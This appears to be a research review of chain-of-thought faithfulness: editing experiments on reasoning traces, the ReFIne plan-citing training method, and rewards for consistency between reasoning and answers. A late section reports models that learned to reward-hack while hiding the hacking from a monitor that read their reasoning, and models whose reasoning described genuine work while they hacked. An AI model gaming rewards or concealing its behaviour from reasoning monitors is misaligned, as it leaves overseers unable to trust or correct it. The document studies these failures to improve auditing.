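Someone reading only the ordinary responses would not have predicted this. Qwen3 32B's unedited responses were consistent 99% of the time, but it passed the full test only 73% of the time. For a 70-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 93% and 56%. Across all twelve models, most failures happened after the insertion rather than in the original response.

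The break came at different points in different models. When gpt-oss 120B became inconsistent after an insertion, 86% of the breaks came right after the inserted argument. The model began reasoning towards a different answer without identifying a flaw in the argument. In a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 63% of the breaks came between the reasoning and the explanation that followed it, so an auditor who read only the reasoning could easily misjudge the answer the model was about to give.

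The models passed on 70% of legal questions, but only 28% of mathematical problems and 24% of programming problems. Larger models did not consistently do better. The larger Qwen3 model scored higher than the smaller one, but the larger gpt-oss model scored lower. Adding reinforcement learning after ordinary training on examples lowered the score from 60% to 46% in one family of models and from 61% to 51% in another. This fits the decline between the two Qwen-based models that Xiong and colleagues tested.

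However, the overall failure rate probably overstates unfaithfulness. Suppose a model would normally answer A, reads an inserted argument for B, points out the flaw and answers A. Its text accurately describes what happened, but both the reasoning and the answer still support A. Under the published definition, the insertion had no causal influence and the model fails. Xiong and colleagues would count the same behaviour as a pass.

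This matters most in mathematics and programming, where a capable model can often prove that the inserted argument is wrong. A lack of causal influence accounted for just over half the failures in those subjects. Some of those models may have corrected the error openly, so their low scores are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than unexplained changes of direction.

A finer check also produces more failures. When Han and colleagues compared each reasoning step with the next, rather than treating the reasoning as one block, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 73% to 47%. Much of that drop occurs because one apparent break among many steps is enough to fail the check.

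### Testing whether the reasoning was needed

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* explains why reading alone can't replace these experiments. It divides faithfulness into three requirements, using P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer:

| Requirement | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | H(A \| C) is low | Someone who reads the chain has little doubt about the answer |
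| Completeness | I(P; A \| C) ≈ 0 | Once they have read the chain, the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer |
| Necessity | A depends causally on C | Changing the chain changes the answer |

A traceability check that confirms the answer follows from the steps tests something close to sufficiency. If a hint influences the answer but doesn't appear in the chain, the chain lacks completeness. Of the three properties, only necessity depends on what would have happened with a different chain, so a transcript can't establish it.

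In one of the paper's experiments, researchers trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems whose prompts included a hint that was right 75% of the time. They changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the chain of thought and measured which change shifted the answer more. As ordinary reinforcement learning went on, the answer depended increasingly on the prompt. Several training methods designed to weaken the prompt's direct influence on the answer kept it about equally dependent on both, or made it depend more on the chain of thought.

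Interventions can also give misleading results. In one study, researchers tried to measure whether a model's chain of thought was necessary for its answer by blocking access to the chain while the model produced the answer. They compared two models in cases where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3 8B acknowledged the hint in 89% of these cases and a DeepSeek model in 54%, so the researchers expected Qwen's answers to depend more on its chain, but blocking the chain affected Qwen's answers less than the DeepSeek model's.

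They conclude that the measure is unreliable on its own. Their comparison may be partly at fault, because a model can acknowledge a hint in its reasoning without needing that reasoning to reach its answer. For example, it could mention the professor's suggestion and still take the answer straight from the prompt.

### Measuring a step's influence without editing it

Du and colleagues resampled the model's own reasoning, instead of using artificial text, to measure how much each step changed the chance of reaching the original answer. In mathematical solutions by the non-thinking Qwen3 1.7B, only about 2% of steps lastingly changed that chance by ten percentage points or more.

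On a measure that combines precision and recall, the best judge model without special training scored about one-ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allows at finding the important steps. Judges trained for the task reached roughly half that limit when the model's final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% of it when the answer was right. The important steps are therefore especially hard to identify from the text of a correct solution, and an auditor looking for post-hoc reasoning will often be examining correct solutions.

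A step can be necessary for the answer and still score close to zero on this measure. After writing 12 × 8 = 96, a competent model will almost always subtract the 10 broken bottles next. Writing 96 − 10 = 86 therefore hardly changes its chance of answering £258, even though the last calculation uses the 86. If an auditor changed that 86 to 80, the answer might well change to £240.

Resampling shows whether a step changed the likely outcome, while editing shows whether later text responds to what the step contains. Editing is better suited to a traceability check because a trace link is a claim about what a later step uses.

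### Is the edited text too unnatural?

A model might react to an edit because the text is unusual, not because it uses that step in ordinary reasoning. The wording of an edit does matter. On GPQA, QwQ passed 40% of the time when Xiong and colleagues inserted the false option labels as an ordinary step, and 69% of the time when they presented the same kind of change as a second thought.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing each edit with a harmless one. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) pairs an edit that changes an intermediate value with a *placebo*, an edit that keeps the meaning and should not change the answer. If the placebo changes answers just as often, the model is reacting to the presence of an edit rather than to the changed value. It also helps to require the specific answer that follows from the edit, since a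 model whose reasoning was merely disrupted is unlikely to give £240 by chance.

It also helps to edit text the model wrote itself. Xiong and colleagues took many of the drafts in their main results from other models, so they repeated the tests with each model's own drafts. Average pass rates for inserted steps changed by less than a tenth. Consistency with an altered conclusion changed more, and for one 14-billion-parameter model it rose from 46% to 59% on GPQA. Results from other models' drafts are therefore a fair guide to how a model treats inserted steps, but a poorer guide to whether it follows a draft's conclusion.

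### Shouldn't a good model reject a false edit?

If someone changes 12 × 8 = 96 to 12 × 8 = 98 in a model's reasoning, the best response is to notice the mistake. A test that requires the answer £264, which follows from the altered step, would penalise a model for correcting the error.

A partial solution is to count an explicit correction as a pass, as Xiong and colleagues do, because a model that writes "12 × 8 is 96, not 98" has kept its text and its answer connected. The auditor should worry about a model that leaves 98 uncorrected but answers £258, which does not follow from it.

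Good judgement also can't explain all the failures, because models sometimes fail to follow correct edits too. When a model's checklist contained errors, Somov and colleagues replaced it with the correct one and asked for the answer again. If models rejected edits only because they were false, they should have followed these corrections readily, but in most cases they followed them less often than the false edits. The comparison is imperfect because models needed correcting only on questions they had got wrong, which were probably harder for them. Even so, correcting a model's checklist doesn't guarantee that its answer will change.

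The models may not have realised that they were supposed to follow the edited version. Somov and colleagues therefore told them that someone might have altered the work and that they should prioritise the work as given over everything else. With the strongest wording, Qwen3 235B's strict score on chemistry rose from 0.70 to 0.86, but its score on code traces fell from 0.16 to 0.14. A misunderstanding might explain some of the chemistry failures, but it doesn't explain why the model kept overriding the code traces.

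Even if a model silently resists an edit and still answers £258, it may have used its original steps when they were correct. Someone who adds up a bill on paper relies on the paper, but if a friend secretly changed a digit, they might notice and redo the sum in their head. That would show that they had another way to reach the total, not that they had ignored the paper the first time.

Conversely, a model that had memorized £258 might follow an edited step to £240 simply because the step is now in its context. Lanham and colleagues therefore treat each of their tests as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not as proof that the reasoning is faithful. Using new numbers in the question makes both results easier to interpret.

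### What if the auditor can't edit the reasoning?

Most of these experiments need a model that will continue from altered text as if the text were its own. Anyone can do this with an open model, but the companies behind closed models often prevent it. Han and colleagues note that some commercial systems verify a signature on the reasoning, so they reject an altered trace.

As a substitute, Han and colleagues placed the flawed argument in an earlier turn of a conversation and asked the model to continue the reasoning. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 87% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 13%. But GPT-5.1 often treated the argument as somebody else's and criticised "the user's reasoning". Criticising someone else's mistake is sensible, but it reveals little about how the model uses its own steps. Han and colleagues left both results out of their main comparison.

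This objection is largely right for outside auditors. The companies can edit their own models' reasoning, and could publish the results or give a trusted evaluator access to do so. Until they do, the evidence about editing comes mainly from open models well behind the best commercial ones, and their failure rates may not apply to the commercial models. An outside auditor can still change the question and see whether the answer and the explanation change together, but this tests the whole response and can't show which link failed.

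## What happens when a model is trained to follow and cite its own plan?

A developer can reward a model for writing a plan, referring back to it, and giving an answer that agrees with its steps. This should make a traceability check much easier to run. It also changes what the result means, because training favours the same features the check tests for.

*ReFIne* is the most complete attempt so far. Researchers at the University of California San Diego released it in October 2025 and later added many experiments. They trained three small Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, to write every solution in six labelled sections. For the bottle problem, the sections might look like this:

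| Section | What the model writes there | Bottle example |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The question in its own words | "Find the takings from the unbroken bottles" |
| Facts | Every quantity and condition it will use | 12 crates, 8 bottles in each, 10 broken, £3 each |
| Plan | Numbered steps without calculations | "1. Find the total. 2. Subtract the broken bottles. 3. Multiply by the price." |
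| Think | The derivation, with references to earlier sections | "From the facts, there are 12 crates of 8, so step 1 of the plan gives 96" |
| Final answer | The result and a brief justification | "£258" |
| Self-assessment | A short audit and a confidence score from 0 to 10 | "Each step is simple arithmetic. Confidence: 9/10" |

In software terms, the model captures its links while it works, so a checker doesn't have to recover them all afterwards.

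### Imitation, then rewards

In the first of two training stages, the researchers prompted Qwen3 8B to write the sections one at a time for 10,000 mathematical problems. For the derivation, they instructed it to name the earlier section it was using at each step, and to correct any mistake it found in an earlier section and explain the correction. The researchers discarded roughly 2,000 traces with wrong answers and trained the three models to imitate the rest. Because they checked only the answer, a trace that skipped a planned step but still reached the right answer could have stayed in.

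The second stage was reinforcement learning on 2,000 problems, of which Qwen3 8B had previously failed 1,400. The researchers used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several solutions to each problem, four in this case, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Each solution earned four rewards:

- *Correctness* (r_corr) is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.
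- *Structure* (r_struct) is 1 if every section label appears exactly once and in order.
- *References* (r_ref) depends on which earlier sections the derivation mentions.
- *Confidence* (r_conf) is 1 − (p − y)², where p is the confidence score divided by 10 and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A score of 8 earns 0.96 if the answer is right and 0.36 if it is wrong. Leaving the score out brings a penalty.

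The total is the average of the four:

R = 0.25 r_corr + 0.25 r_struct + 0.25 r_ref + 0.25 r_conf

The formula for the reference reward is

r_ref = ⅓ × 1["understanding" ∈ think] + ⅓ × 1["facts" ∈ think] + ⅓ × 1["plan" ∈ think]

Each term in brackets is 1 if the word occurs anywhere in the think section. A derivation of the bottle problem that began "My understanding of the facts suggests a plan" would earn the full reward for these terms, even if it then left out the broken bottles. Because the weights are equal, writing those three words earns as much reward as getting the answer right.

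None of the four rewards tests whether the derivation carries out the plan. The models could have learned to carry out the plan from the traces they imitated, but the reinforcement learning rewarded them only for mentioning it.

### Citing the plan and carrying it out

The reference reward appears to have worked as intended. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's derivations referred to the understanding section 7% of the time after imitation alone and 94% of the time after reinforcement learning. The rate rose from 16% to 86% for the facts and from 32% to 82% for the plan.

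The researchers also had a judge model, QwQ 32B, decide whether each derivation followed the plan exactly. These are the smallest model's results on AIME, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and two other sets of mathematical problems:

| Questions | Cites the plan, before | Cites the plan, after | Follows the plan, before | Follows the plan, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 32% | 82% | 95% | 94% |
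| GPQA | 40% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| MATH-500 | 56% | 97% | 90% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 53% | 99% | 93% | 94% |

Across all three models and all four sets of questions, the average score for following the plan was 94% both before and after training, so counting references did not measure adherence. A check for literal references would have failed about two thirds of the AIME derivations written before training, although the judge rated nearly all of them as following their plans.

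The "before" models had not been trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference reward, though little else seems likely to have produced so many references. The researchers also trained a version of the smallest model without that reward, but did not report how often it cited or followed its plan.

With scores this close to the maximum, the judge might have been too lenient to detect an improvement. The researchers checked its verdicts on the 8-billion-parameter model against Claude Opus, a judge from a different model family, and against crowd workers, who rated 20 problems from each set, with three workers to a problem:

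| Questions | QwQ 32B | Claude Opus | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| GPQA | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| MATH-500 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| GSM8K | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The researchers treat all three sets of scores as confirming that the model follows its plan. But on the two hardest problem sets, human raters gave the model noticeably lower scores than either judge model. The judge models may have missed departures from the plan, just as Mittal and Arike's judges failed to notice deleted steps, or the human raters may have struggled to follow competition mathematics. The human raters assessed plan-following only for the fully trained model, so we can't tell from their scores whether reinforcement learning helped.

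There is another reason to doubt the judges' near-perfect scores. The judges were told to fail any derivation that skipped, reordered or added a step. Yet 10% to 14% of the text blocks in the trained models' derivations began with phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me double-check", which signal an extra check or a change of mind. When the researchers applied the same training to a model based on Llama, its reasoning on AIME averaged about 22,000 tokens, and QwQ passed 96% of those traces. Reasoning that long almost certainly contains steps that a short numbered plan does not. The judges were probably checking whether the derivation broadly kept to the plan, which is a reasonable test but a much looser one than they were given.

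### Were the references more than decoration?

To check whether the models were inserting stock phrases to collect the reward, the researchers gave Claude Opus each block that cited an earlier section, along with that section's content, and asked whether the block really used it. Opus judged 92% to 98% of the references to be grounded, depending on the model and the questions.

That is good evidence that the references usually fit their surroundings, so most were probably not superficial links. But the facts section largely repeats the question, so a step that multiplies 12 by 8 and cites the facts will look grounded even if the model took both numbers from the question. Wallat and colleagues found the same problem with citations. The researchers also did not report testing Opus on references they knew to be empty, so the share it misses is unknown.

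Their second defence was an intervention on solutions with right answers. They multiplied every number in the understanding, facts and plan sections by a random factor between 2 and 5, then had the model rewrite its derivation from that point with the original question still in view. The researchers reasoned that the answer should not change if the model wasn't using those sections. Accuracy fell by 4 to 50 percentage points.

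Some of that drop would have happened without any edit. If a model solves a problem on half of its attempts, and someone picks one successful attempt and has the model try again, it will fail half the time. The researchers did not report a comparison in which the model rewrote its derivation from unaltered sections. But the selected problems are ones the model tends to get right, so its accuracy on a second attempt should be at least as high as its usual accuracy. That puts a ceiling on how much of the drop a second attempt could explain:

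| Questions | Model | Usual accuracy | Drop after the edits | Largest drop a second attempt alone could cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.7B | 84% | 37 points | 16 points |
| GSM8K | 4B | 91% | 22 points | 9 points |
| GSM8K | 8B | 95% | 10 points | 5 points |
| MATH-500 | 8B | 95% | 4 points | 5 points |
| AIME | 8B | 67% | 19 points | 33 points |
| GPQA | 1.7B | 25% | 50 points | 75 points |

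On GSM8K, the edits clearly mattered for all three models. The 50-point drop is the least informative result, though it looks the most impressive. GPQA questions have four options, so a model with 25% accuracy is doing no better than guessing, and many of its correct answers would have been wrong on a second attempt even without the edits.

Even a real loss of accuracy doesn't show that the model followed the edited sections. Suppose the edits change the bottle problem's 12 crates to 36, the 8 bottles to 16, the 10 broken bottles to 40 and the price of £3 to £6. A model that uses those numbers should calculate (36 × 16 − 40) × 6 and answer £3,216. A model that detects the conflict with the question and then reasons incorrectly might answer £700. Both answers lower accuracy equally, but only the first shows that the answer depends on the facts and plan in the way the references imply. Somov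 and colleagues avoided this problem by requiring the specific answer that followed from each edit.

The 8-billion-parameter model still answered about 90% of the GSM8K problems correctly, even though every number in its early sections was wrong. The researchers read some of the larger models' derivations and found that the models first used the altered numbers, then reread the question and corrected themselves. Stating such a correction openly is faithful, and it is what the training examples taught the models to do, but the researchers did not report how often the models did so. The result shows that, on easy problems, the larger model did not need its facts and plan as long as it still had the question.

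*ReFIne* suggests in its main text that following the plan makes post-hoc storytelling less likely, but acknowledges in an appendix that consistency alone does not establish that the early sections influence the derivation. There it limits the editing result to "commitment faithfulness", meaning that the reasoning keeps to what the model has already stated. Whether the text reflects the model's internal computation "remains an open problem".

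### Disclosing a hint

The best evidence that *ReFIne* improved faithfulness comes from a test that none of its rewards covered. The researchers added to each question a sentence in which an authoritative professor gave the right answer. They then measured how often the model's text mentioned this hint in cases where the model had been wrong without it and was right with it.

For comparison, they trained a baseline version of each model on the same amount of data, but with ordinary reasoning instead of labelled sections and with correctness as the only reward. On AIME, the 8-billion-parameter *ReFIne* model disclosed the hint 96% of the time and its baseline 66%. For the smallest models, the figures were 73% and 48%. Here are the averages over all four sets of questions, along with those for the original Qwen3 models before either kind of training:

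| Model size | ReFIne | Baseline | Original Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 79% | 65% | 81% |
| 4B | 94% | 66% | 75% |
| 8B | 93% | 79% | 73% |

The labelled format did much better than either alternative for the two larger models. In the smallest, it mostly preserved the level of disclosure, which the baseline training reduced. The gains also varied by subject. On a set of common-sense questions, the 8-billion-parameter model and its baseline both disclosed the hint 97% of the time.

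The researchers attribute the improvement partly to the facts section, which encourages the model to list every premise before it starts, including the professor's answer. This helps a traceability check a great deal, because the check can follow a listed influence to the steps that use it but would miss an unstated one, which breaks no link. But a model can list the professor's answer as a fact without acknowledging that it decided the outcome. The *ReFIne* models were more open about the hints than the baselines were, but the hints also influenced them more, improving their accuracy by about 1.35 times as much.

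It is less clear whether rewarding references helped. When the researchers removed that reward from the smallest model's training, disclosure fell from 73% to 68% on AIME and from 86% to 80% on GPQA, but rose from 75% to 79% on GSM8K. They took the declines as a sign that the reward mattered, but chance differences between training runs could also explain them. When the researchers trained the full version three more times with identical settings, disclosure ranged from 66% to 76% on AIME and from 79% to 88% on GPQA, and both ranges include the results from the version without the reward.

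### Can the model audit its own trace?

The self-assessment section is at least partly a traceability check that the model runs on itself. To test whether the model's confidence rating depends on the quality of the reasoning, the researchers replaced words and numbers in finished traces with random ones, kept the final answer, and had the model rate its confidence again.

When random words and numbers were inserted into the trace, average confidence fell for every model and set of questions. The researchers took this as a sign that the model evaluates its reasoning, but the drops were often tiny. On AIME, the smallest model's average score fell from 6.7 to 5.2, while the largest model's fell only from 8.6 to 8.2. On GSM8K, the largest model's score fell from 9.80 to 9.67. An auditor would want a much larger drop for a trace corrupted in this way. The scores may depend mainly on how plausible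 the answer looks or how hard the question is.

The labelled format also lowered accuracy on three sets of harder competition problems, where the *ReFIne* models solved fewer problems than their baselines at every size. The largest solved 57% of the problems from AIME 2025, while its baseline solved 68%. On the four main sets of questions, accuracy was broadly similar to the baseline's.

### Rewarding answers that agree with the reasoning

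Other researchers have rewarded consistency between the reasoning and the answer, because training for right answers alone can weaken it. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning For Multi-modal Large Langauge Models* (2025) reports that ordinary GRPO made models more accurate on multiple-choice questions about images and videos, but less likely to give the answer their reasoning supported. *OS-Oracle* (2025), which trains models to judge actions on a computer screen, describes a similar mismatch between a model's reasoning and its verdict.

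The simplest remedy uses exact recomputation. In *See, Measure, and Reason* (2026), a model examines images of tissue, reports counts of what it observes, and answers a question based on them. Its reward is

R = V × (Acc + β × Con) − γ × (1 − V)

V is 1 if the response has the required structure and 0 otherwise, and the constants β and γ set the weights. Acc is 1 if the answer is right. Con is 1 if the answer agrees with the model's own counts, whether or not those counts are right. Suppose a model counts 14 cells of one type and 9 of another, and answers that the second type is more common. If that answer is right, Acc is 1 but Con is 0, so a reward based on accuracy alone would not penalize the mismatch.

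When no exact rule can check whether the reasoning matches the answer, a second model can do it. *CLARity* (2025) uses a small language model to identify which options the reasoning treats as correct. The model being trained loses reward if those options differ from its final answer, or if the small model can't find clear verdicts on the options. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) instead uses a slowly updated copy of the model being trained to estimate how likely the answer is, given the reasoning. Accurate responses get a bonus if this likelihood is high compared with that of other responses to the same question.

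These rewards increase agreement. In *GRPO-CARE*, consistency between reasoning and answer rose from 57.9% with ordinary GRPO to 82.4%, and accuracy rose on all three levels of the benchmark, for example from 46.7% to 53.4% on the third. But more agreement doesn't always bring more accuracy, as another version of the method greatly increased consistency but made training unstable and lowered overall performance. *CORA* (2026) found that a similar reward helped more on visual puzzles than on another set of visual questions, and attributed this to the puzzles' greater reliance on intermediate reasoning. That fits the evidence that written steps matter most when a model can't reach the answer without them.

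Training can make a model's reasoning and answer agree in two ways. Suppose the reasoning supports option A, but a hint leads the model to answer B. Training could teach the model to answer A, which would make the reasoning more influential, or to write an argument for B, which would make the reasoning harder to question. Both changes earn the same reward for agreement, and an auditor can't tell them apart from a higher consistency rate, as Somov and colleagues' preference training on fact-checking illustrated.

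The answer-consistent method partly separates these cases. It keeps the model's reasoning, shuffles the options and has the model answer again, so the reward depends on an intervention as well as on the text. A model that had settled on the letter B would now choose different content. But the check would miss a model that ignored its reasoning and solved the question again from the video, because it would pick the right content in either order. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on video questions and 1.5 points on mathematical ones, and it restored the lost agreement between reasoning and answer.

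### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Korbak and colleagues' hopes for chains of thought depended partly on developers not grading the reasoning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that broke this condition by accident. A penalty for *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, also covered the model's written reasoning.

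Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small run that was not part of any production model:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

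Someone who monitored only the words would have concluded that hacking had become rarer. If the 26% rise means 26% more hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline. However, this compares only two runs, and the sizes of the changes may not carry over to other models. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

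The reasoning can also become misleading when nobody penalises its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeats earlier experiments on reward hacking with open models. In some runs, the researchers added a KL penalty, a common way to discourage a model from drifting too far from its original outputs. The models still learned to hack, but their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. The penalty presumably kept the reasoning close to what the original model would have written, even though the trained model behaved differently. *ReFIne* set this penalty to zero.

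These cases don't show that every reward applied to reasoning makes it less faithful. Google's accidental penalty discouraged the model from mentioning a shortcut. *ReFIne* rewarded the model for adding references and gave it a place to list its premises, and it disclosed hints more often. A reward for agreement falls between the two, because it doesn't penalise disclosure itself, only reasoning that reveals a conflict with the answer.

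### What a pass is worth after training

Training can make a check less informative even if it does no harm to the reasoning. Suppose again that 30% of traces are unfaithful, and that 95% pass the check, which is about how often QwQ judged the *ReFIne* models to have followed their plans. Of 1,000 traces, 300 are unfaithful and 50 fail. Even if all 50 failures are unfaithful, so are 250 of the 950 traces that pass. A pass therefore lowers the auditor's estimate of the chance that a trace is unfaithful from 30% to no lower than about 26%. On GSM8K, 99% of the smallest model's derivations contain the word "plan", so checking for that word could lower the estimate only to about 29%.

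Training might also have made unfaithful traces rarer, in which case the auditor should start from a figure lower than 30%. The pass rate can't show whether that has happened, because it would be just as high if the models had only learned to write text that passes. Finding out requires a test that wasn't used in training. The hint test met this requirement for *ReFIne*, because no reward depended on disclosing hints. An edit with a predictable answer could do the same for models trained to agree with their own reasoning. If a developer later rewarded models for passing either test, that test's results would also become harder to interpret.
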